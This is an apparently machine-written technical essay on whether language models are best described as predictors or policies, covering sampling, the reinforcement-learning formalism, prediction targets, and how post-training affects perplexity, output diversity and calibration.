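# Whether "predictor" and "policy" describe a language model or the process that trained it

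## Predictor and policy: definitions and the four claims they carry

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The network processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Some people call such a network a predictor because its probabilities look like forecasts of text. Others call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do.

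People argue about which name is right. Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. Responding to the same debate, Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that emphasizing next-token prediction confuses levels of description. Such disputes are hard to settle because either word can carry a claim about how developers trained the network, what it computes, what people do with its output, or what that output changes afterwards.

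### Probabilities, sampling and training

Given the text "The patient should take", a small network trained on many medical notes might give "aspirin" a probability of 1/2, "ibuprofen" 1/4 and "paracetamol" 1/4, with a negligible amount left for the rest of the vocabulary. These probabilities form a distribution, written $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$, which is called conditional because it depends on the text so far. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the network gives "daily" a probability of 1/5 after "The patient should take aspirin", then "aspirin daily" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10.

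The network produces only the probabilities. Separate software generates text by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the network again on the longer text. The simplest method is sampling, which draws each token with its given probability. Another is greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token and here would write "aspirin" every time. A setting called temperature covers the range between these two methods. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the likeliest tokens. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, so the three drugs come out at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

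Developers first train the network on a large body of existing text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust its parameters to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. At every position in pretraining, the network reads the real text up to that point, whereas during generation it reads its own earlier tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this difference in its definitions of the two procedures. A network with no training beyond pretraining is a base model.

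*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling act and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, responds with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his terms.

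Post-training, the work that separates these two models, draws on three kinds of material:

- Demonstrations are prompts with good answers attached. The network learns from them by the same log loss as before, on different text.
- Preferences are judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict such judgments and use its score as a reward, a number that further training pushes the language model to increase.
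- Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, for instance whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Recipes differ widely in how much data they use. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, which set the early pattern, was trained on about 10,000 demonstrations, whereas Tülu 3 used about a million, along with about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. All of this training changes the probabilities in the conditional distribution but not the kind of object the model is. Both before and after post-training, the model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token.

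### What "policy" means, and why it is not "agent"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns to each situation, or state, either an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The definition doesn't require the rule to be good, to be learned or to serve a purpose, so a thermostat that chooses between on and off by coin flip also has a policy.

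Reinforcement learning researchers often call the trained system an "agent" instead. Alex Turner objects to this in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023). He wants to find out which kinds of training produce systems that plan and pursue goals, and calling every trained system an agent assumes the answer. He compares it to a detective calling one of the suspects the criminal. Textbooks were also calling policies agents by 1995, well before anyone could have studied what deep networks learn. Turner prefers "policy", which describes what the system does and leaves open how it does it. A policy might search internally for the action with the best outcome, but Turner would call that computation agentic only after someone had found it.

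Under his definition, the policy is the mapping from texts to token probabilities determined by the network and the sampling procedure together. The small medical network therefore supports several policies, which give aspirin a probability of 1/2 at temperature 1, 2/3 at temperature 0.5, and 1 under greedy decoding. The policy matches the network's own probabilities only at temperature 1 with no further filter on the tokens.

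An unsigned review beneath Turner's post grants that he has a point but objects that he takes it too far, partly because he never defines an agent. The reviewer offers two definitions. Under the first, an agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to plan towards a goal, and carries out its plans. The reviewer thinks this describes a whole training algorithm better than the policy it produces, which would qualify only if it could itself learn by trial and error within a single run. Under the second, an agent is whatever pursues a goal effectively across many unfamiliar environments, and a policy trained in one environment may fail badly in the next. The reviewer concludes that reinforcement learning and agency are more closely related than Turner allows. That may well be true, but it is a point about training algorithms. Under both definitions a system can be a policy without being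 an agent, which is enough to justify Turner's choice of words. The same is true under the simpler definition of an agent as a system that selects actions for their expected effects.

### One mathematical form

Any language model fits the definition of a policy, with no change to the network. The translation uses a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system passes from state to state according to the actions it takes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the version for language models, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives nearly the same one:

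- The state is the prompt together with every token generated so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The transition appends that token to the text. It involves no chance, since the same text and the same token always make the same longer text.
- The process stops when the action is a token that marks the end of the reply.
- The reward, where there is one, usually arrives only at that last step and scores the whole reply.

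The state has to be the whole text so far because, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, the latest word alone holds too little of the history to determine what should follow. The conditional distribution $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$ then maps each state to probabilities of actions, so it is a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) made this observation before ChatGPT, in one sentence of its background section.

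What counts as one action is a matter of convenience. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level process, in which each token is an action, from a response-level process, in which the whole reply is one action and the process ends after one step. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both versions describe the same network. Rafailov and colleagues note the oddity that developers commonly learn the reward for whole replies but optimise token by token.

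Under the formalism, a language model can be described as a probability distribution or as a policy in both pretraining and preference training. The reward is part of the decision process and isn't needed to define the policy, so a base model never trained on a reward is as much a policy as a model trained with RLHF. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over text during pretraining and as a policy during preference training, and describes the switch as a change of perspective. The paper also recasts preference training as estimating the probability distribution that governs which answers annotators prefer.

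### Relabelling works in both directions

Predictors and policies share more than a form. Without further conditions, a short calculation shows that any policy can be called a predictor and that any distribution can look like the result of pursuing a reward, so neither label fits better than the other.

Start with an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and sample actions from it. Let a forecaster with probabilities $q$ try to predict these samples, scored by log loss. The forecaster's average loss is

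$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl(-\log q(a)\bigr) = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its choices are. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi$, so the best possible forecast of the samples is $\pi$ itself. With logarithms to base 2, the medical network at temperature 1 predicts its own next token with an average loss of 1.5 bits, while a forecaster who gives the three drugs equal chances loses about 1.585. The network's prediction is "perfect" in the sense that nobody who sees only the text so far can do better on average, even though it can't tell which drug will come up.

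This makes every policy a predictor, including the thermostat with the coin, because it treats the policy's own output as the target. In the ordinary sense, a predictor's probabilities estimate a separate target and can be wrong about it, which is impossible when the target is the policy's own samples.

Now go from distributions to rewards. Take any distribution $p$ that gives every token some probability above zero, and define the reward of a token as $r(a) = \lambda \log p(a)$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Add an entropy bonus $\lambda H(\pi)$, a payment for keeping choices spread out that reinforcement learning often includes to encourage exploration. The total that a policy $\pi$ earns is then

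$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\lambda\log p(a) + \lambda H(\pi) = \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

$$= -\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) \;\le\; 0.$$

The total reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $p$. So $p$ is the optimal policy for a reward made from its own log-probabilities. The medical example, with $\lambda = 1$ and logarithms to base 2, gives aspirin a reward of −1 and the other two drugs −2 each:

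| Rule for the next token | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always aspirin | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each drug equally often | −1.667 | 1.585 | −0.082 |

The same argument applies to whole replies, provided that they end. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the reply, the entropy bonuses add up likewise, and the total is again the negative of a divergence.

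Without the bonus, "always aspirin" would win, at −1 against −1.5. This is typical, because an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy with no randomness in it, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A distribution that spreads its probability can then be optimal only if the tokens it uses are tied. Giving everything the same reward always produces a tie, but it also makes every policy optimal, so optimality no longer distinguishes one policy from another.

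Cao and colleagues prove a more general theorem for decision processes with finitely many states, an entropy bonus and some discounting of later rewards. Every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for a whole family of reward functions, with exactly one for each possible assignment of long-run values to the states. Setting all the values to zero gives the log-probability reward above. Rafailov and colleagues similarly show that any language model is optimal for some reward in the token-level process, though they warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

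A reward inferred from a policy therefore adds no information about the network. It would add information if it helped predict what the network does under changed conditions, which is the reason Cao and colleagues give for wanting to know the specific reward a decision-maker faces. Two rewards can fit the same present behaviour but imply different behaviour in a new environment. Observations in a single environment cannot distinguish them, but Cao and colleagues show that observations of optimal behaviour for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify that reward up to a constant.

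So we cannot tell from a language model's form whether it is "really" a predictor or a policy. Anyone who thinks only one of the words is true of it must be relying on some further fact.

### The four claims

Four such facts account for most of what people mean, and each has a version that goes with "predictor" and a version that goes with "policy":

1. The claim about training is that the network's parameters come from lowering log loss on existing text, or else from raising a reward on the network's outputs.
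2. The claim about internal computation is that the network arrives at its probabilities by estimating what some source of text would produce next, or else by comparing tokens according to their expected effects.
3. The claim about use is that people read the probabilities as estimates, or else that they or their software carry out the chosen tokens as actions.
4. The claim about feedback is that the network's outputs leave its later inputs as they would have been, or else that they change them.

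As a claim about internal computation, "policy" means much more than it does in reinforcement learning. It means that the network compares tokens by their expected effects, which would make it an agent. Turner warns against inferring such a mechanism from the name.

Suppose a hospital trains the medical network from scratch on its own notes, using only log loss. Half of the notes that contain "The patient should take" continue with "aspirin", so the network learns to give "aspirin" a probability of 1/2. Under the claim about training, "predictor" is the right word for this network. If the hospital had then rewarded the answers that senior doctors preferred, "policy" would also be right, because both procedures would have shaped the parameters.

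A researcher next examines how the network computes the three probabilities from the text. She might find that it represents the ward, the diagnosis and the habits of the doctor who wrote the note, and computes the probabilities from these. Or she might find that it represents how each patient would fare on each drug, and assigns more probability to the drugs that lead to recovery. Good doctors prescribe what works, so the two mechanisms could give identical probabilities on ordinary notes. They would differ on unusual notes, such as those by a doctor well known for prescribing the wrong drug. She can't use the training procedure or the output on ordinary notes to determine in advance which mechanism she will find.

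The hospital then uses the network, with the same parameters, in two departments. In the records office, a program runs it over finished notes and flags improbable words, so that "The patient should take asparagus" goes back to the typist. This program doesn't sample any tokens, and the network serves as a predictor. In the clinic, another program takes the most likely continuation and shows it to the doctor as advice, which some patients then follow. Here the token serves as an action.

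The clinic's use of the network creates feedback. Suppose that four doctors in ten adopt whatever the screen displays and the other six prescribe as before, choosing aspirin half the time. The screen displays aspirin, so the share of aspirin in new notes is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. A year later the hospital retrains the network on these notes, and it learns to assign aspirin a probability of 0.7. The training still minimizes log loss on existing text, with no reward, and the new figure accurately forecasts the new notes, but the network's own advice helped create the prescribing habit it now predicts.

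## What a predictor must be a predictor of

The word "predictor" has a definite meaning only once someone names a target, which is the distribution or event that the probabilities are about and would be scored against. The hospital's retrained network gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.7. This is an accurate forecast of what doctors will write in their notes, but it could be badly wrong as an estimate of how often aspirin is the right drug.

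### Text, events and best answers

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three targets that people have in mind when they read a language model's probabilities:

- The distribution of source text is how often each continuation follows the prompt in the kind of writing that the network learned from.
- The probabilities of events are how often things happen in the world, which writers may report unfaithfully or not at all.
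- The best answer is the single response to a query that scores highest for accuracy or some other quality.

Wagner and Abend reserve "prediction" for giving the best answer and call the other two tasks "distribution estimation". In ordinary usage, a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain is also making a prediction.

Their example is a biased coin that lands heads more than half the time. Suppose heads comes up in 60 percent of tosses, but writers mention heads more readily than tails, so 75 percent of the sentences that report a toss report heads. A network that estimates the text should give "heads" a probability of 0.75, and one that estimates the event should give it 0.6. A network that has to name the result of an unseen toss should give it 1, because always guessing heads is right 60 percent of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60 percent of tosses is right only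 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

| Probability given to "heads" | Log loss on new sentences (bits) | Log loss on new tosses (bits) | Sampled guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.811 | 1.049 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.883 | 0.971 | 52% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 60% |

Each row is the best in only one column. The infinite losses arise because a network that gives tails zero probability receives an infinite penalty the first time tails appears. Whether 0.75 is a good prediction depends on which column is chosen.

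Real text differs from the world in this way. Wagner and Abend cite work in which models favored heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair, and other work in which models tended to describe bananas as green. The banana result probably occurs because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

The same network can have different prediction targets depending on the prompt. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" ought to match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is always "are", so its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise researchers who treat the difference between these two probabilities as a defect in the model.

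If every sentence in the training text accurately reports a toss that the writer saw, the text and the coin have the same distribution, so a predictor of one also predicts the other. But if the writers haven't seen the toss, know that the coin favors heads and want to guess correctly, they will all write "heads". A base model trained on their sentences with ordinary log loss would learn to give "heads" a probability of 1, and it would predict the text accurately. So a very concentrated distribution doesn't by itself show that a network has stopped predicting text.

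A user can also ask the model to state the coin's bias in words. The best answer is then "60 percent", and the estimate of the event's probability is in the content of the reply, whatever probability the network gave to those tokens. Wagner and Abend think that, of the common ways to use a model, only this one has the probabilities of events as its target.

### Whether a tuned model's numbers measure goodness

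A base model is trained with log loss on a corpus, so its target is clearly the text of that corpus. Post-training makes the target harder to name. Some people who discuss RLHF conclude that a tuned model no longer predicts tokens at all. They think its outputs measure how good a continuation is by the standards of the tuning, rather than how probable it is. They apply this to training on demonstrations as well as training on rewards.

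The view is right that reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities worse estimates of human text. Suppose a base model begins its answers to a medical question with "Take" 10 percent of the time and "Although" 5 percent of the time. Answers that begin with "Take" give clear instructions and receive high rewards, while those that begin with "Although" become muddled. Reinforcement learning might then raise "Take" to 60 percent because of what tends to follow it. Human writers haven't started to use the word more often, so 60 percent is a worse estimate of human text than 10 percent was.

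"Goodness" is still a poor name for what an answer's probability measures, because probabilities must add up to 1 and degrees of goodness need not. If a model divides its probability equally between two excellent answers and then learns a third that is just as good, the probability of each of the first two falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though neither answer has become worse. A policy that maximized reward and nothing else would give the best answer a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0, whether that answer was almost as good or terrible.

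The view is also wrong about training on demonstrations. The developers still use log loss, and the network's target is what the demonstrators would write. Anyone can collect new demonstrations from the same people and score the network's predictions of them.

One reply to the goodness view is that the numbers are still exact probabilities of the model's own outputs. This refutes the claim that they are no longer probabilities, but it is true of every policy, so it doesn't show that the model predicts anything outside itself. Knowing what developers optimized the numbers for doesn't show this either. Researchers have to measure whether a tuned model still predicts each target, such as human text or the right answers to questions.

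### Predicting human text after RLHF

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made such a measurement for human text in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss per token in bits. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a forecaster just as uncertain, so lower is better. The small medical network from earlier has an average loss of 1.5 bits on text that follows its own distribution, which is a perplexity of about 2.8. A forecaster who gives the network's three drugs equal chances has a perplexity of 3.

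The base models were Llama 2, from Meta, and OLMo, an open model. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and compared OLMo with its own RLHF version. They scored all of them on nine bodies of text:

- Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and scientific papers, as examples of common pretraining text
- BBC news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were built
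- Humpback, a set of instructions with responses
- three sets of conversations with chat assistants

The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models in every comparison. This is unsurprising for web pages and scientific papers, because tuning trains a model to write something else. The result for instructions and chat is more informative, because the base models predicted that text better too, even though it is the kind that tuning is meant to produce.

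Li and colleagues then tested whether further training would restore the tuned models' earlier ability. They trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from each of the nine sources, using the ordinary pretraining objective, and the tuned models still did worse. Li and colleagues claim only that the ability isn't trivial to recover. It might still be present in the parameters and return with more training or a different method.

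A tuned model could also keep tokens in the right order but become overconfident. Its perplexity would then rise sharply, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. To check this, the researchers counted how many wrong candidates each model ranked above the right one on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the task is to supply the last word. Overconfidence alone would not change this count. After tuning, it rose from 7.62 to 9.99 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter one. So tuning had changed the order of the candidates as well as how probability was spread among them.

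The tuned models concentrated probability on a few tokens mainly when continuing their own output. Li and colleagues generated text by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 90 percent. When a tuned model was given text it had generated this way, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the tuned models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

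The same concentration appears across whole replies. The researchers generated 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts. They used a stricter sampling cutoff for the base models, 70 percent, so that both kinds of model produced about the same variety of short phrases. Even so, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of the tuned model's replies on average, and a run of 25 tokens, about a sentence, appeared in roughly a quarter of them. To see where the shared passages fell, the researchers lined up the replies with software that biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences. For a prompt about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the tuned model's replies had the same long passages in the same order, with varied wording in between. The researchers call these passages anchor spans, and they found none in the base model's replies to a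 prompt about gene editing.

Li and colleagues suggest that the anchor spans work as an implicit outline, and they looked for signs of it inside the smaller Llama 2 model. They trained a linear probe, a simple model that extracts information from a network's internal activity, to identify the tokens one, two and three steps beyond the one the network was predicting. The probe used activity from the 28th of the model's 32 layers. It succeeded more often on the tuned model's own text than on the base model's own text.

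The probe's higher accuracy is weak evidence of planning, because a probe would do better on repetitive text even if the network represented nothing beyond familiar phrases. The paper gives the same explanation. It also reports that the base model's internal activity predicted the tuned model's future tokens better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's, which suggests that the tuned model writes only a narrower range of what the base model can write.

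The paper calls tuned models "agent models" and proposes that acting and predicting compete for a network's limited capacity. A system that writes a long answer must be able to predict roughly what it will write later, since one incoherent token can spoil the rest, while a system that predicts other people's documents must allow for everything they might write. These demands conflict within one passage, but a network could in principle allow for many possibilities when it continues a stranger's document and plan ahead when it writes a reply. The experiments show how far these particular models fell short of doing both, but not whether a better method could achieve it.

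The experiments also can't show which part of the training caused the damage. Each compares a base model with its fully tuned version, which combines the effects of training on demonstrations and on preferences. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the experiments isolates training on verifiable rewards. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random seeds.

### Other recipes and later models

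Later work confirms the rise in perplexity but suggests it is less uniform. *BehaviorBox* (2025) finds that perplexity is more than 4 points higher for Llama 2 7B Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a preference-tuned version of OLMo 7B. An automatic search for kinds of text on which one model predicts better than the other found 26 for the Llama pair. The chat model was ahead on 17 of them, including web markup and various features of narrative style. In both pairs, the tuned model was better at predicting conversational phrases. A tuned model can therefore predict some kinds of text better than its base model even if it is worse on average, which the averages in Li and colleagues' comparison would not show.

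*Information Capacity* (2025) reports the same general loss in more recent models. It measures how well a model can compress plain text, which amounts to measuring log loss, since a better predictor can encode the text in fewer bits. It also notes that some developers now mix synthetic instructions and responses into the pretraining text, so a model released as "base" may already have had some of the training the comparison is meant to isolate.

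*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures the variety of a model's replies, a different quantity from perplexity, after each stage of training. On creative writing prompts, the base model scores 0.540. Training on demonstrations cuts the score to 0.276, and the later stages bring it to 0.202. Three other models went through reinforcement learning straight from the base model, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. They score between 0.533 and 0.546, close to the base model. On one set of instructions, however, two of the three fall from 0.319 to about 0.18. Reinforcement learning still didn't narrow these models in general, and most of the loss in the usual sequence occurred during training on demonstrations.

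*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a case closer to the coin, in which the user wants the token probabilities to match a distribution that the model can state correctly. Even base models are unreliable at this, and all three in the comparison failed whenever there were five options. Instruction tuning made this weakness worse across model families with quite different training recipes, including Mistral 7B, which is publicly described as tuned on demonstrations without RLHF. Neither extra training as such nor the wording of the prompt explains the effect. A Qwen model was about as good as before after training on trillions more tokens of text without instructions, and the effect also appears when the prompt stays fixed and only the parameters move gradually from the base model's values to the tuned model's.

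### Calibration before and after post-training

Perplexity scores a model against text. To score a model against correct answers, researchers often use calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In the coin example, a forecaster that gives heads a probability of 60 percent on every toss is perfectly calibrated, even if it can't tell one toss from the next. Always giving heads a probability of 100 percent is the best policy for guessing, but it is badly calibrated because heads comes up only 60 percent of the time.

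The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report for the general claim that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

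Newer measurements agree. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. From the probabilities each model gave the letters A to D, they computed the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. They sorted the probabilities into ten bands, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its size.

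They tested the tuned versions twice, once with the chat template (the markup that separates a user's turns from the assistant's) and once with the same plain prompt the base models received.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0664 | 0.1176 | 0.1666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0572 | 0.0796 | 0.1087 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0425 | 0.2395 | 0.2415 |
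| Qwen3 30B | 0.0397 | 0.1134 | 0.1373 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0619 | 0.3835 | 0.4214 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1028 | 0.2226 | 0.2453 |

Every tuned model is worse calibrated than its base model under both prompts, although it also answers more questions correctly. The loss of calibration ranges from a few hundredths for the larger Llama to more than a third for the smaller Gemma, so a single figure would misrepresent the effect of post-training.

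Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answer is one token. In open-ended answers, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either string understates the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not.

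Their explanation shows how a text predictor can become calibrated about its answers. Suppose a base model is 70 percent confident on some class of questions but correct on only 60 percent of them. It could lower its log loss by giving less probability to every phrasing of its top answer, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. This works only if the network can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The researchers therefore expected calibration to fail when a model reasons at length before answering. It did fail, including in base models, so pretraining on text alone doesn't guarantee calibrated answers.

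Wagner and Abend find tuning's damage to calibration unsurprising and think many researchers have misread it. If a tuned model's target is the best answer, its probabilities should exceed its chance of being correct, just as the best way to guess a coin that favors heads is to say heads every time. Benchmark scoring pushes in the same direction. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

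This accounts for some of the evidence, but not for cases where someone asks the model in words how confident it is. In those cases, on Wagner and Abend's own account, the target is the probability of the event. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options. With the chat template, the tuned model in every pair was again worse calibrated than the base model, with errors from 0.41 to 0.71, though the base models were often not well calibrated either. Part of the trouble was that the tuned models gave the same answer a percentage 18 points lower on average when it appeared in the user's turn than when it appeared as their own.

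### Prompting a tuned model back to plain continuation

If the prompt helps to set the target, the right prompt might make a tuned model predict ordinary text again. janus, who wrote the essay *Simulators* under that pseudonym, reports that certain prompting techniques do this. They put post-trained models such as Claude into what janus calls "base model mode", in which the models continue text much as base models do. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under janus's supervision, wrote a script that sent such prompts to another copy of itself, and Claude then described the results in a forum comment. janus vouches for the comment's factual claims.

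The evidence is anecdotal because janus describes a resemblance between Claude's output and a base model's but gives no measurements. For a real base model, however, janus has published numbers. When given a forum comment by the writer Gwern and prompted to continue with the commenter's name, the base version of GPT-4 assigned about 92 percent probability to Gwern. A similar test of Claude in base model mode would be stronger evidence than samples that look right, because a tuned model can imitate the rambling style of a base model and still assign poor probabilities to what people write.

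The plain-prompt column of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results is the closest thing to a controlled test. Dropping the chat template improved calibration in all six tuned models, but on average it removed less than a fifth of the gap to the base models. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and a single simple prompt, so janus's techniques could still do better on open-ended text. To find out how much of the old predictor comes back, one could measure a tuned model's perplexity on unseen documents, with and without such a prompt, and compare both figures with its base model's.

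## Training objectives: log loss and reward

The claim about training is the easiest of the four to check, because the developers know how they trained the model. People often turn it into a rule that supervised training, in which a network learns to match given examples, makes predictors, and reinforcement learning makes policies. We need the formulas for the two kinds of training to test this rule, and they are more alike than you might expect from the names.

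### Two update formulas

Both kinds of training change the network's parameters in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a chosen quantity rises fastest. Let $\nabla \log p(x \mid s)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $x$ after text $s$. A small step along it makes $x$ more likely after $s$ and the other tokens less likely in total, since the probabilities add up to 1.

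Pretraining averages this gradient over the tokens of the corpus:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,x)\sim\text{corpus}}\bigl[\nabla \log p(x \mid s)\bigr].$$

Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, averages it over tokens $a$ that the model itself samples, and multiplies each term by a reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[r(s,a)\,\nabla \log p(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

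On paper the change is one extra factor and a different subscript, but it covers three separate choices:

- **Who supplies the outputs.** In pretraining, human writers and other outside sources have already produced the text. In policy-gradient training the model produces it, so a token that the model never samples can never earn a reward.
- **What scores them.** Pretraining raises the probability of every corpus token, whether the sentence is true, false or badly spelled. A reward can depend on anything that yields a number.
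- **How far the credit runs.** In pretraining each token has its own term, computed with the real text before it, and the corpus fixes what comes afterwards. No token gains probability for making later tokens better. In reinforcement learning one reward usually multiplies the gradients of all the tokens in a reply, so an opening word can become more likely because good answers tend to follow it.

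Developers can vary these choices one at a time. For instance, they can have a model write many replies, discard the bad ones, and train on the rest with ordinary log loss.

### When the reward is a match with the corpus

Suppose that the model samples a single token and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the corpus token $x$, and 0 otherwise. Only one term of the average is then left:

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,r(s,a)\,\nabla\log p(a \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\nabla\log p(x \mid s).$$

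If a model receives a reward of 1 for sampling the corpus token and 0 otherwise, its expected update is the log-loss update multiplied by the probability it gives that token. For any single example, the two updates have the same direction but different sizes. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the reward update is half the size of the log-loss update. At 0.01 it is a hundredth of the size, because the model samples the right token only once in a hundred attempts on average and gets no reward for the others, whereas in pretraining the corpus supplies the right token every time.

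Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Diversity or Precision?* that log loss can also be written as a reward objective. If each token is treated as a complete one-step episode, minimizing log loss is equivalent to policy-gradient training with a reward of $1/p(x \mid s)$ for the corpus token and zero for every other token. They pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters with modified versions of this reward. Increasing the reward for the corpus token concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer tokens, while perplexity settled at about the same low level.

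Next-token prediction is one-step reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the model's current probability $p$ of the token in the training text. The reward is $1/p$ if the model samples that token and zero otherwise, so its average is $p \times 1/p = 1$ for every model that gives the token any chance at all. Each step of pretraining has the form of a policy gradient, but pretraining doesn't move the model toward a policy with a higher average reward, because no policy averages more than 1.

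### A corpus with two continuations

The factor $p$ matters when the same text has more than one continuation. Suppose a phrase in a corpus is followed by A 70 percent of the time and by B 30 percent of the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. A model gives A probability $q$ and B probability $1 - q$. It can be trained on log loss or on a reward of 1 for each sampled guess that matches the corpus.

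| Probability given to A | Average log loss (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of $q = 0.7$, while the reward keeps rising until the model always says A. The gradient of log loss with respect to $q$ weights each example by one over the probability of its token. At $q = 0.7$, the examples of A have a total weight of 0.7/0.7 and those of B have 0.3/0.3, so they balance. The gradient of the reward doesn't divide by the probability, so the weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B at every $q$, and raising $q$ always increases the reward.

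Both procedures could fairly be called training to predict the next token, but one produces the frequencies of the text and the other produces the best guess. Wagner and Abend distinguish these as two of the targets.

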